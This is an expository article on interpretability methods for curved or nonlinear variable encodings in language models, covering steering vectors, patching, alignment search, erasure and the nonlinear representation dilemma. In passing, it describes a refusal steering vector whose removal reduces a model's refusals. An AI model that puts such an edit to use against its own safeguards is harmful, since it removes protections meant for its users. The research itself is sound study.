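# Intervening on nonlinearly encoded variables inside language models

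## How language models store variables and how researchers read and change them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each word or part of a word, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the text, such as the day of the week it mentions or a city's latitude. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for this information inside the network and study how the network uses it. The most direct way to test their findings is to edit the numbers. If researchers have correctly found how the numbers represent the day of the week, they should be able to change Tuesday to Friday there without changing the text, and the model's answers should change to match.

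Most tools for finding and editing a variable assume that it lies along a straight direction in the space of the model's activations. This assumption works well enough for many variables but fails for others, in three rather different ways that are all called "nonlinear".

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The list has 768 numbers in the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4,096 in the open model Mistral 7B. Each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and when researchers describe directions, distances or curves in a model, they are referring to this space.

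A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's activation on its own. Neither part replaces the activation. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

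where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the activation once attention has added its share. The running sum is the residual stream. Because layers add, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 10 stays in the sum through all the later layers, unless one of them happens to cancel it.

### What it means to hold a variable

A variable is a quantity that takes one of several values, as the day of the week takes one of seven. A neural network contains only numbers, so Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use cause and effect to define what it means for a network to hold a variable. One example is a circuit with four binary inputs. An intermediate variable $B_1$ is 1 when the first two inputs agree, $B_2$ is 1 when the last two agree, and the output is 1 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. A neural network implements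 this circuit if some of its internal parts match $B_1$ and $B_2$, so that setting those parts by hand changes the network's output just as setting $B_1$ and $B_2$ changes the circuit's. In the small network they analyse, $B_1$ corresponds to a pair of units rather than any single unit, and equals 1 when the two units have the same value.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims about how a model represents a variable. The first, about formation, is that the activation contains the value in a form that a simple readout can recover. The second, about use, is that changing the value inside the activation changes the output accordingly. According to the survey, either claim is meaningful only for a stated model, place in the model, variable and set of inputs. One example is a small GPT model trained on records of the board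 game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, which suggested a nonlinear code. But the code was linear for a slightly different variable, whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and readouts of that variable were right 99% of the time.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind most of the tools has a name, the linear representation hypothesis, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state it in two parts. Every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and an activation is a sparse sum of such representations:

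$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a direction that represents one concept, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that concept for the input $x$. "Sparse" means that most strengths are zero on any given input. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", whose activation might sum directions for France, capital cities and art, but probably not one for baseball. On the usual view, there are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Nearly right angles are enough, and researchers call this arrangement superposition.

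The idea goes back to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were itself a vector that could be added or subtracted. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on the tests then in use but under 30% on a larger benchmark. The name for the idea caught on after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on superposition. By Lee and colleagues' count, five papers had used the term by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025.

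The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions became the working assumption partly because of how networks are built. Much of a network consists of affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset), and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that training may therefore favour features that line up with directions, since these maps can handle them with little distortion. The hypothesis is also convenient, because if a concept is a direction, researchers can measure it with a dot product and change it by adding a vector. Methods that assume the hypothesis have often worked, too. But much of the literature uses it to justify linear methods without testing it, and Lee and colleagues point out that a study that never tries a nonlinear method cannot rule out that one would have done better.

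The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that all features are linear directions, and the weak version says that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the linear features. Researchers therefore have to ask of each variable whether it is encoded linearly.

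### Tools for reading and changing activations

The simplest tool for reading a variable is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations with known labels and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ predicts the label of an activation $h$. A probe for the weekday would compute seven scores from each activation, one per day, and predict the day with the highest score.

Researchers commonly change a model's behaviour with a steering vector $v$. In the difference-of-means version, $v$ is the average activation over prompts with one property minus the average over prompts with another. Researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ during a run, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$. In the standard example, which Barez and colleagues work through, $v$ is the average over requests that the model refuses minus the average over matched requests that it grants. Adding $v$ strongly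 shifts the model towards refusing, and removing it has the opposite effect. An average over prompts that share one value of a variable is a centroid, so this kind of steering vector goes from one centroid to another.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a source prompt, save an activation, and substitute it for the matching activation in a run on a base prompt. They don't need to find a direction first. If the source prompt is about Tuesday, the base prompt is about Friday, and the patched run gives the answer for Tuesday, then the activation encoded the day, possibly along with much else. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen flat subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the new activation is $h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$. Researchers can then change, for example, the two dimensions that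 seem to encode the day while leaving unchanged those that encode the language of the sentence.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method learns which subspace to intervene on. It rotates the base and source activations, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent finds the rotation that makes these interventions have the effects a proposed algorithm predicts. The paper shows why the rotation matters with a network that computes logical "and" from two inputs using two hidden units. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the hidden units sum to more than 1.8. On the base input (0, 1), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input (1, 1), the first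 unit is 0.60. If the first unit held the first input, copying its value across would make the network behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the two units are first rotated back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate equals one of the inputs, and copying the first coordinate gives "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way (both pairs equal, or both unequal). They also reached 100% on a language model that judges whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The entailment score made the explanation look somewhat better than it was, because the apparent single variable for entailment could be broken down into the identities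 of the two words. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model.

A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the directions in play:

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

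Here $E$ computes the strengths $z$, and $D$ adds up the corresponding directions. One direction that Anthropic found this way in its model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength made the model write more about the bridge. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which such directions, used as probes, did not consistently beat simple linear baselines.

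These tools depend to different degrees on the variable being stored linearly. Steering with a vector assumes that the same direction changes the variable from any starting activation. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation as a combination of fixed directions. Distributed alignment search assumes only that the variable lies in a flat subspace, and a two-dimensional subspace can contain a circle. Patching a whole activation requires no assumption about the variable's shape, so it doesn't reveal that shape.

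### Decoding a variable does not show that the model uses it

A probe can score well on information that no later layer uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. It can also detect something that merely correlates with the variable or, if it is flexible enough, fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and check how accurate it still is. Even a high score free of these problems is little evidence of how the model organises its activations. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), such a score is equally consistent with the variable spanning the dominant directions of variation and with it accounting for only a small fraction of the variance.

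Showing that a model uses a variable requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes the activation's component along a probe's direction $w$. If performance on some task then drops, the model was relying on the deleted component. Unchanged performance is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable, since the model may store a second copy elsewhere.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how interventions can also mislead. Suppose one direction correlates with the variable but has no effect on the output, while another can affect the output but barely varies on ordinary inputs. A subspace that combines the two will pass a patching test, because the difference between the source and base activations along the first direction also shifts the activation along the second to values it never normally takes, which changes the output as expected.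 The experimenter then wrongly concludes that the model uses this subspace in normal operation. The patch misleads because it pushes activations off-manifold, meaning outside the region they occupy on ordinary inputs. An edit along a straight line can do the same when the values of a variable lie on a curve.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

In sense (a), the values lie on a curve inside a small linear subspace. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week as a ring in calendar order. They call such a feature linear because a low-dimensional flat subspace contains it, and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. No rotation splits the ring into independent parts, so it also differs from a pair of one-dimensional variables, as latitude and longitude might be.

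Whether a ring counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Lee and colleagues list the weekday circles among the counterexamples. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), prefers to drop the requirement that a feature be one-dimensional and to keep the requirements that features add together and that a stronger feature be a longer vector. A ring can meet both. *How to track your tangent space* notes that a sparse sum of concept vectors can also produce curves when the strengths of some concepts are heavily correlated. Curved encodings like this are easy to miss with a linear probe. A straight line can separate each of seven points on a circle from the other six, so the probe can identify every day correctly without revealing that the days form a ring.

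In sense (b), something that no linear probe can read carries the value. The clearest case is magnitude. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest ones used the same direction for a token wherever it stood in the list and marked its position by size, roughly as in

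$$h = 1\cdot e_{\text{first}} + 0.1\cdot e_{\text{second}} + 0.01\cdot e_{\text{third}}$$

where each $e$ is the direction of the token in that place. To recover the third token one has to identify and subtract the first two. No direction means "the third token is c". Magnitude also matters in an ordinary linear code, but there it expresses how strongly a concept is present, and a dot product reads it off. In the recurrent networks it determines which place in the list a token belongs to, and that breaks Olah's rule about scaling. If representations in large models did this, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board". For transformers the evidence is thin. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that direction mainly steers attention while magnitude modulates how intensely later parts process the activation, which is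 a long way from showing that magnitude holds a variable in the same manner.

Sense (c) concerns what happens after a push. Neuroscientists call a state an attractor if a circuit's own dynamics bring it back there after a small disturbance. In a transformer, the later layers would have to bring it back. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations moved off their usual path tended to drift back towards it, more reliably after pushes in the middle layers than at the start. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space in which small changes hardly alter the output, with sharp changes at the borders. This is weaker evidence of an attractor than activations drifting back, since later layers might ignore a push without undoing it. In both cases, a variable's values could lie on a straight line and be easy for a probe to read,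 yet a small steering vector might do nothing and a larger one might abruptly change the model's behaviour. A variable could also be nonlinear in both sense (a) and sense (c), for example if its values formed a ring whose points resisted being pushed off it but slid freely around it.

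## What a fixed steering vector does to a curved code

The simplest curved code is a circle. Suppose a model stores the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and the days spaced 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees apart. Suppose also that the model's later layers don't correct for interventions. Trigonometry then gives the effect of each standard intervention on the day.

### Seven days on a circle

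Monday is the point (1, 0) and Tuesday is (0.623, 0.782), so the steering vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782). Thursday is at 154.3 degrees, or (−0.901, 0.434). Adding the same vector to Thursday to try to reach Friday gives (−1.277, 1.216), a point at 136.4 degrees with radius 1.76, which is back towards Wednesday and far off the circle. The correct step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.868), which points straight down, while the Monday-to-Tuesday vector points mostly up.

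Here is the result of adding that vector to each of the seven days:

| Starting day | Intended day | Angle reached | Radius reached | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 51.4° | 1.00 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 81.0° | 1.58 | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 108.8° | 1.86 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | Friday | 136.4° | 1.76 | Thursday |
| Friday | Saturday | 164.8° | 1.32 | Thursday |
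| Saturday | Sunday | 197.9° | 0.63 | Friday |
| Sunday | Monday | 0.0° | 0.25 | Monday |

Only three days end up nearest to the intended one. Tuesday lands only 4 degrees past its border with Wednesday, and Sunday lands at the correct angle but at a quarter of the proper radius. Friday and Saturday move backwards. Averaging the seven correct one-day steps does not help either, because they have the same length and point in seven evenly spaced directions, so their average is zero.

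A rotation by 51.4 degrees works from every day:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.623 & -0.782 \\ 0.782 & 0.623 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.901 \\ 0.434 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.901 \\ -0.434 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation that takes Thursday to Friday is a linear map, so the only problem with the steering vector is that it adds the same vector to every activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists this among its hypotheses for why steering fails on many individual prompts, suggesting that a constant shift may be too limited a function to approximate the change the model needs.

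Moving between two known days is easier, since the vector from Monday to Thursday takes Monday to Thursday. But the straight line between them passes 0.22 from the centre, where the activation hardly encodes any day. A point moving along the circle would be closest to Tuesday or Wednesday for two thirds of the distance. On the straight line, it is closest to those days for only 29% of the distance, all of it near the middle, and closest to Monday or Thursday for the rest. An interpolation in equal steps therefore looks like a sudden switch even if the model's response to the angle is smooth.

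Adding a large enough multiple of Tuesday's own vector can also steer any starting day to Tuesday, because the result is closer in angle to Tuesday than to any other day. From Thursday the multiple has to exceed 2.25, which makes the activation more than 2.25 times as long as that of any ordinary weekday. So a fixed vector may pass a test that checks only whether the model now answers "Tuesday", but still produce an activation that no ordinary text would produce.

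Subspace patching does better because it replaces the old coordinates with the source's. The result is on the circle whenever the source was, whatever the starting day. But the researcher needs a source activation for every target day and has to patch the whole plane. Replacing only Monday's horizontal coordinate with Thursday's gives (−0.901, 0), which is inside the circle, halfway between Thursday and Friday.

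Linear probes can still be used to identify every day. But a linear probe that predicts the day's number, from 1 to 7, can explain only 66% of the variance, because no straight axis across a circle puts all seven days in order.

All of this describes centroids, and single activations are much more scattered. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found that activations for the same weekday in web text scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart.

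### Two values on concentric circles

Suppose a variable has two values. Activations lie on a circle of radius 1 for the first value and on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre for the second. They are spread evenly around each circle, and their angle may carry some other variable. A threshold of 1.5 on the distance from the centre separates the two values perfectly. But both centroids are at the centre, so the difference-of-means vector is zero, and so is any multiple of it.

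Linear concept erasure, which edits activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen concept, also fails when the class means coincide. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean. For a convex loss, such as the log loss common in training probes, Jensen's inequality then implies that the probe's expected loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, the probe would then give the same output for every class, so it can't beat a constant guess.

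The paper's erasure method, which has the same name, follows from this result:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. On the weekday ring, the covariance with the seven labels spans the whole plane, so the method collapses all the days to the centre and the erasure succeeds. On the concentric circles, the covariance is zero, so $P$ is zero and the method leaves every activation unchanged.

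The theorem that linear probes fail here applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one, so a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance. A line that just touches the inner circle has a third of the outer circle, and none of the inner circle, beyond it. With equal numbers of both values, a classifier that uses this line is right two thirds of the time, although a probe trained in the usual way would learn to output a constant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the two values have equal means.

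They also show that erasure can leave a concept linearly readable within subgroups. In embeddings of hospital chest X-rays, a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE equalised the overall mean embeddings of X-rays with and without a tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. These were image models, but equalising overall means can leave subgroup means different in text embeddings too.

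*LEACE* suggests that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for deep networks, because they can usefully be described as encoding features in linear subspaces. This holds for a ring but not for a variable encoded only in the activation's length, which is how the small recurrent networks described earlier marked a token's place in a list.

Editing such a variable is just as awkward. To move from the inner circle to the outer one, a researcher has to double the activation, which means adding a different vector at every angle. Adding a fixed vector of length 1 moves the inner point that lies in its direction to radius 2, as intended, but moves the opposite inner point to the centre. Patching the whole plane changes the radius but also overwrites the angle and whatever the angle encodes. Only rescaling changes the radius without changing the angle.

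### Whether a circle is still linear

Defenders of linear representations can point out that the weekday ring still lies in a plane, which Engels and colleagues accept. Olah, in the 2024 Anthropic update, offers one explanation for why ordinary probes still work on such a feature. Each point on the ring defines a ray from the centre with a fixed meaning, so a researcher interested in only one day can still look for a single direction. On this view, the ring is something like a continuous family of one-dimensional features.

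The reply works for reading, patching and erasing, since all three can operate on the plane. It doesn't justify a fixed vector for "one day later", because Olah also treats a change of meaning as a change in angle. The reply doesn't cover the concentric circles either. They also lie in a plane, but their length encodes the value itself, whereas Olah reserves length for a feature's intensity.

### Why training produces curves

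A model with thousands of dimensions could give each day its own direction, so the ring needs an explanation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around the year. It assumes that, when activations are scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity between the activations for two nearby values is a smooth function $g$ of the values' squared distance $d^2$, and falls as the values move apart. The squared distance between the two activations is then $2 - 2g(d^2)$, which is close to $-2g'(0)\,d^2$ for small $d$. Adding up many small steps shows that a path along the manifold is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the matching path through the values. If the values form a loop, so do the activations, and distances along the two loops are proportional.

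Their tests agree with this, with one exception. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in nearly perfect order along their curve, but recent years were too far apart. The fit improved to 0.99 when Modell and colleagues measured time by the logarithm of the years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. That is plausible, since people write more about recent years, but the theory is hard to refute if researchers can choose the distance after seeing the data.

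A plain arc or circle would be enough to capture which values are similar. Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend curves into further dimensions because later layers can then compute more from them with linear readouts. A linear readout can recover a number $z$ from an arc, but recovering $z^2$ or $z^3$ as well takes more dimensions. The weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B do weave through a third dimension, which the usual flat plots don't show.

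This leaves open where the similarities come from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from word counts. They study word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $M_{ab}$ measure how much more often months $a$ and $b$ do so than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings approximate the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Suppose now that $M_{ab}$ depends only on the number of months between $a$ and $b$, counted around the year, so that $M_{ab} = C(a-b)$. Multiplying the matrix by a wave with $n$ cycles per year returns the same wave, rescaled:

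$$\sum_b C(a-b)\cos\frac{2\pi n b}{12} = \lambda_n \cos\frac{2\pi n a}{12}, \qquad \lambda_n = \sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi n m}{12}$$

The same holds for sines. The waves are therefore the eigenvectors, and month $a$ has the embedding

$$w_a \propto \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi a}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi a}{12},\ \dots\right)$$

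The first two coordinates trace a circle. In Wikipedia, $C$ falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between months, so $\lambda_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The circle therefore dominates, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For historical years, which do not wrap around, a similar calculation gives an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes match the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

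Because of the ripples, advancing the month by one means rotating the first pair of coordinates by 30 degrees, the second by 60, the third by 90 and so on. This is still a single linear map, but a researcher who rotates only the most visible plane leaves the other coordinates at the old month. Olah had warned for similar reasons against dismissing whatever lies outside a clean circular projection as noise.

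Karkada and colleagues reset every count of two months occurring together to the level expected by chance, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which often occurs with December, and "beach", which often occurs with August. Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to recover the order.

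Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give another explanation of the month circle in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and theirs predicts when the circle should disappear. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words in a passage. When two words tend to occur together, overlap between their directions helps the network: "December" in a passage makes "Christmas" more likely, so the direction for "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas". The standard account of superposition treats such overlap as noise that the network has to filter out. With twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten used pairs of opposite directions, and those with twelve gave each feature its own direction. On this view, a code is curved partly because the network is short of dimensions. Penalising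 large weights also favours the correlated arrangement, because it needs smaller weights.

Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that don't come from correlations in the data. A network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) forms circles even though its inputs are uncorrelated, because it computes with sines and cosines. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only those coordinates, and fell to 3% when they removed them. They propose telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the values occur together in the data. This test works in small networks, but it is little help with the months in a language model, because months co-occur in a cycle and, as Engels and colleagues showed, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use their representations of months for modular arithmetic.

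### What the theories leave unexplained

The derivation from word counts applies to fixed word embeddings, while a language model adjusts its activations to the context. The other meaning of "May", as in "may I", shifts its word embedding out of place on the circle of months. But when a language model's prompt makes clear that the month is meant, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how this happens.

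Curves also appear in models whose training data has no word statistics that could explain them. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer attention model to output the largest number so far in a random sequence. The numbers were independent of each other, yet their embeddings formed a curve with roughly the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues find in text. The origin of the curve in this model is unknown.

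A researcher who knows why a curve exists would still not know how to steer along it, because the later computation may use only part of it. In the same small model, one straight axis through the curve determined which number attention selected, and the remaining dimensions determined which number the model then reported. Patching the axis alone changed the selection at 40% of the relevant positions and the reported identity at under 1%. Patching the remaining dimensions changed the identity at 92% and the selection at under 3%. Neither patch preserved the curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports something similar in the language model Qwen, which compares numbers using a linear representation although the numbers lie on a curved manifold. A push along a straight line may be enough to edit such a comparison, whereas advancing the weekday on a ring needs a rotation.

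## Why an unrestricted nonlinear map can fit any explanation

Researchers can use nonlinear tools to look for codes that linear tools may miss. In distributed alignment search, for example, they could replace the rotation with a more flexible function. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the function, a researcher can match almost any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. A perfect match is then no evidence of how the network works.

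### Alignment maps

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network implements it in the cause-and-effect sense described earlier, with internal parts that match its variables. The parts are rarely single neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers, and assign some of the new numbers to each variable. To give a variable in the base run the value it has in the source run, they compute

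$$\tilde h = \phi^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

where $D$ keeps the numbers assigned to that variable and sets the others to zero. The map has to be reversible because the network can continue only from an ordinary activation.

$\phi$ is usually a rotation, but a nonlinear map can do more. For the two concentric circles, it could convert each activation into a radius and an angle, so the researcher could copy the radius and leave the angle unchanged.

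### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts.
- Distinct inputs keep distinct activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output is reachable: some activation produces it, without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
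- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The paper also proves that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, because a model may have tokens that it can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

A toy case shows how the proof works. A network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs whether they are the same. Its middle layer has two numbers. The later layers output "same" if the first number is positive, and do not use the second.

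| Input $(a, b)$ | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | same |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | different |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 3) | different |
| (1, 1) | (1, 4) | same |

The network has already finished the comparison by this layer, but suppose a researcher proposes that the layer still holds $a$ and that later layers compare it with $b$. Let $\phi$ label each activation with the input that produced it, so that (−1, 3) becomes (1, 0). Copying the first label from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 0) gives (1, 0), which $\phi^{-1}$ turns back into (−1, 3). The network then outputs "different", as the proposed algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for all sixteen pairs of base and source inputs, because the map looks up the activation of an input that has the right answer.

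No linear map can do this. If copying some linear part of the activation from (1, 1) into (0, 0) changes the first number from 1 to $1+\delta$, then copying the same part from (0, 0) into (1, 1) changes it from 1 to $1-\delta$. At least one of these results is positive, so the network outputs "same" for at least one of the swaps, but the algorithm predicts "different" for both.

For some algorithms, the map must also handle combinations of values that no input produces. Suppose the algorithm stores whether both bits are 1 and whether at least one bit is 1, and answers "same" if these two values agree. Copying the first value from input (1, 1) into input (0, 0) makes "both are 1" true and "at least one is 1" false, which no input does. The algorithm answers "different" for this combination, so the map can send it to any unused activation with a negative first number, such as (−1, 5). The general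 proof does this layer by layer. Countably many inputs create only countably many combinations, while uncountably many activations lead to each output, so an unused activation is always available.

### Good scores on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They began with hierarchical equality, a task from earlier tests of distributed alignment search that involves comparing two pairs of objects. With a rotation, accuracy for an algorithm that first compares each pair fell substantially in the third layer, as if the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy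 on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for one algorithm, which stores the whole first object and does everything else in one later step. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since the activations did seem to encode the object. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty as a sign of how complex and contrived the required maps are.

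The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

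As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler maps became sufficient. The model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later, and rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. The rotations' accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, so they seem to be the more trustworthy measure. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally, and even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model.

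### Restricting the map

One response is to limit the map's complexity. This could exclude lookup tables and still allow a conversion to radius and angle, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Researchers who faced the same problem with probes proposed testing how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but they never settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code.

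Another response is to test the map on values that were absent from its training data. The nonlinear maps for indirect object identification did well on new sentences with names from the training data but badly on sentences with new names, so an ordinary held-out test set is not enough.

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers if any map is allowed. They see this as a modern version of an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system counts as running almost any program if the definition is loose enough. But they argue that an implementation is a good explanation only if it helps predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who has learned to compare relations between shapes and between faces should be able to do the same with arrows. The toy map from the previous section fails this test because its four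 entries don't help predict behaviour on a fifth input.

A researcher can also settle on the map before intervening. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fit a smooth curve through the centroids of ordinary activations and only then move activations along it, a method they call manifold steering. They don't use the intervention results to fit the curve, so they cannot adjust it to get the results they want.

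Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team made significant gains in locating variables with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. The benchmark's private test set for indirect object identification uses names absent from the public data, so memorised names are less of a worry. But two methods from one team are little evidence about nonlinear maps in general.

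### Interventions that create unnatural activations

The proof's use of spare activations suggests also checking whether an intervention produces states that the network never reaches on ordinary inputs. Linear methods often produce such states. For example, copying one coordinate from Thursday moved Monday off the weekday circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a version of distributed alignment search all moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

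This is harmless for many purposes if the change does not affect what later layers compute. It is misleading if the change activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In a small circuit that Grant and colleagues built, adding the difference between two class averages moved an input from class B to class A, but only by activating a unit that no ordinary member of class A activates.

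One attempt to reduce the problem adds a penalty when training the alignment map. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty also helped the map transfer to classes it had not seen. However, patched activations that are closer to natural ones may still activate a hidden pathway.

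In the toy case, the map that relabels each activation with its input gives a wrong explanation, even though it produces only activations that the network also produces by itself. A check for unnatural states would therefore miss this map, though it would catch the trick with spare activations.

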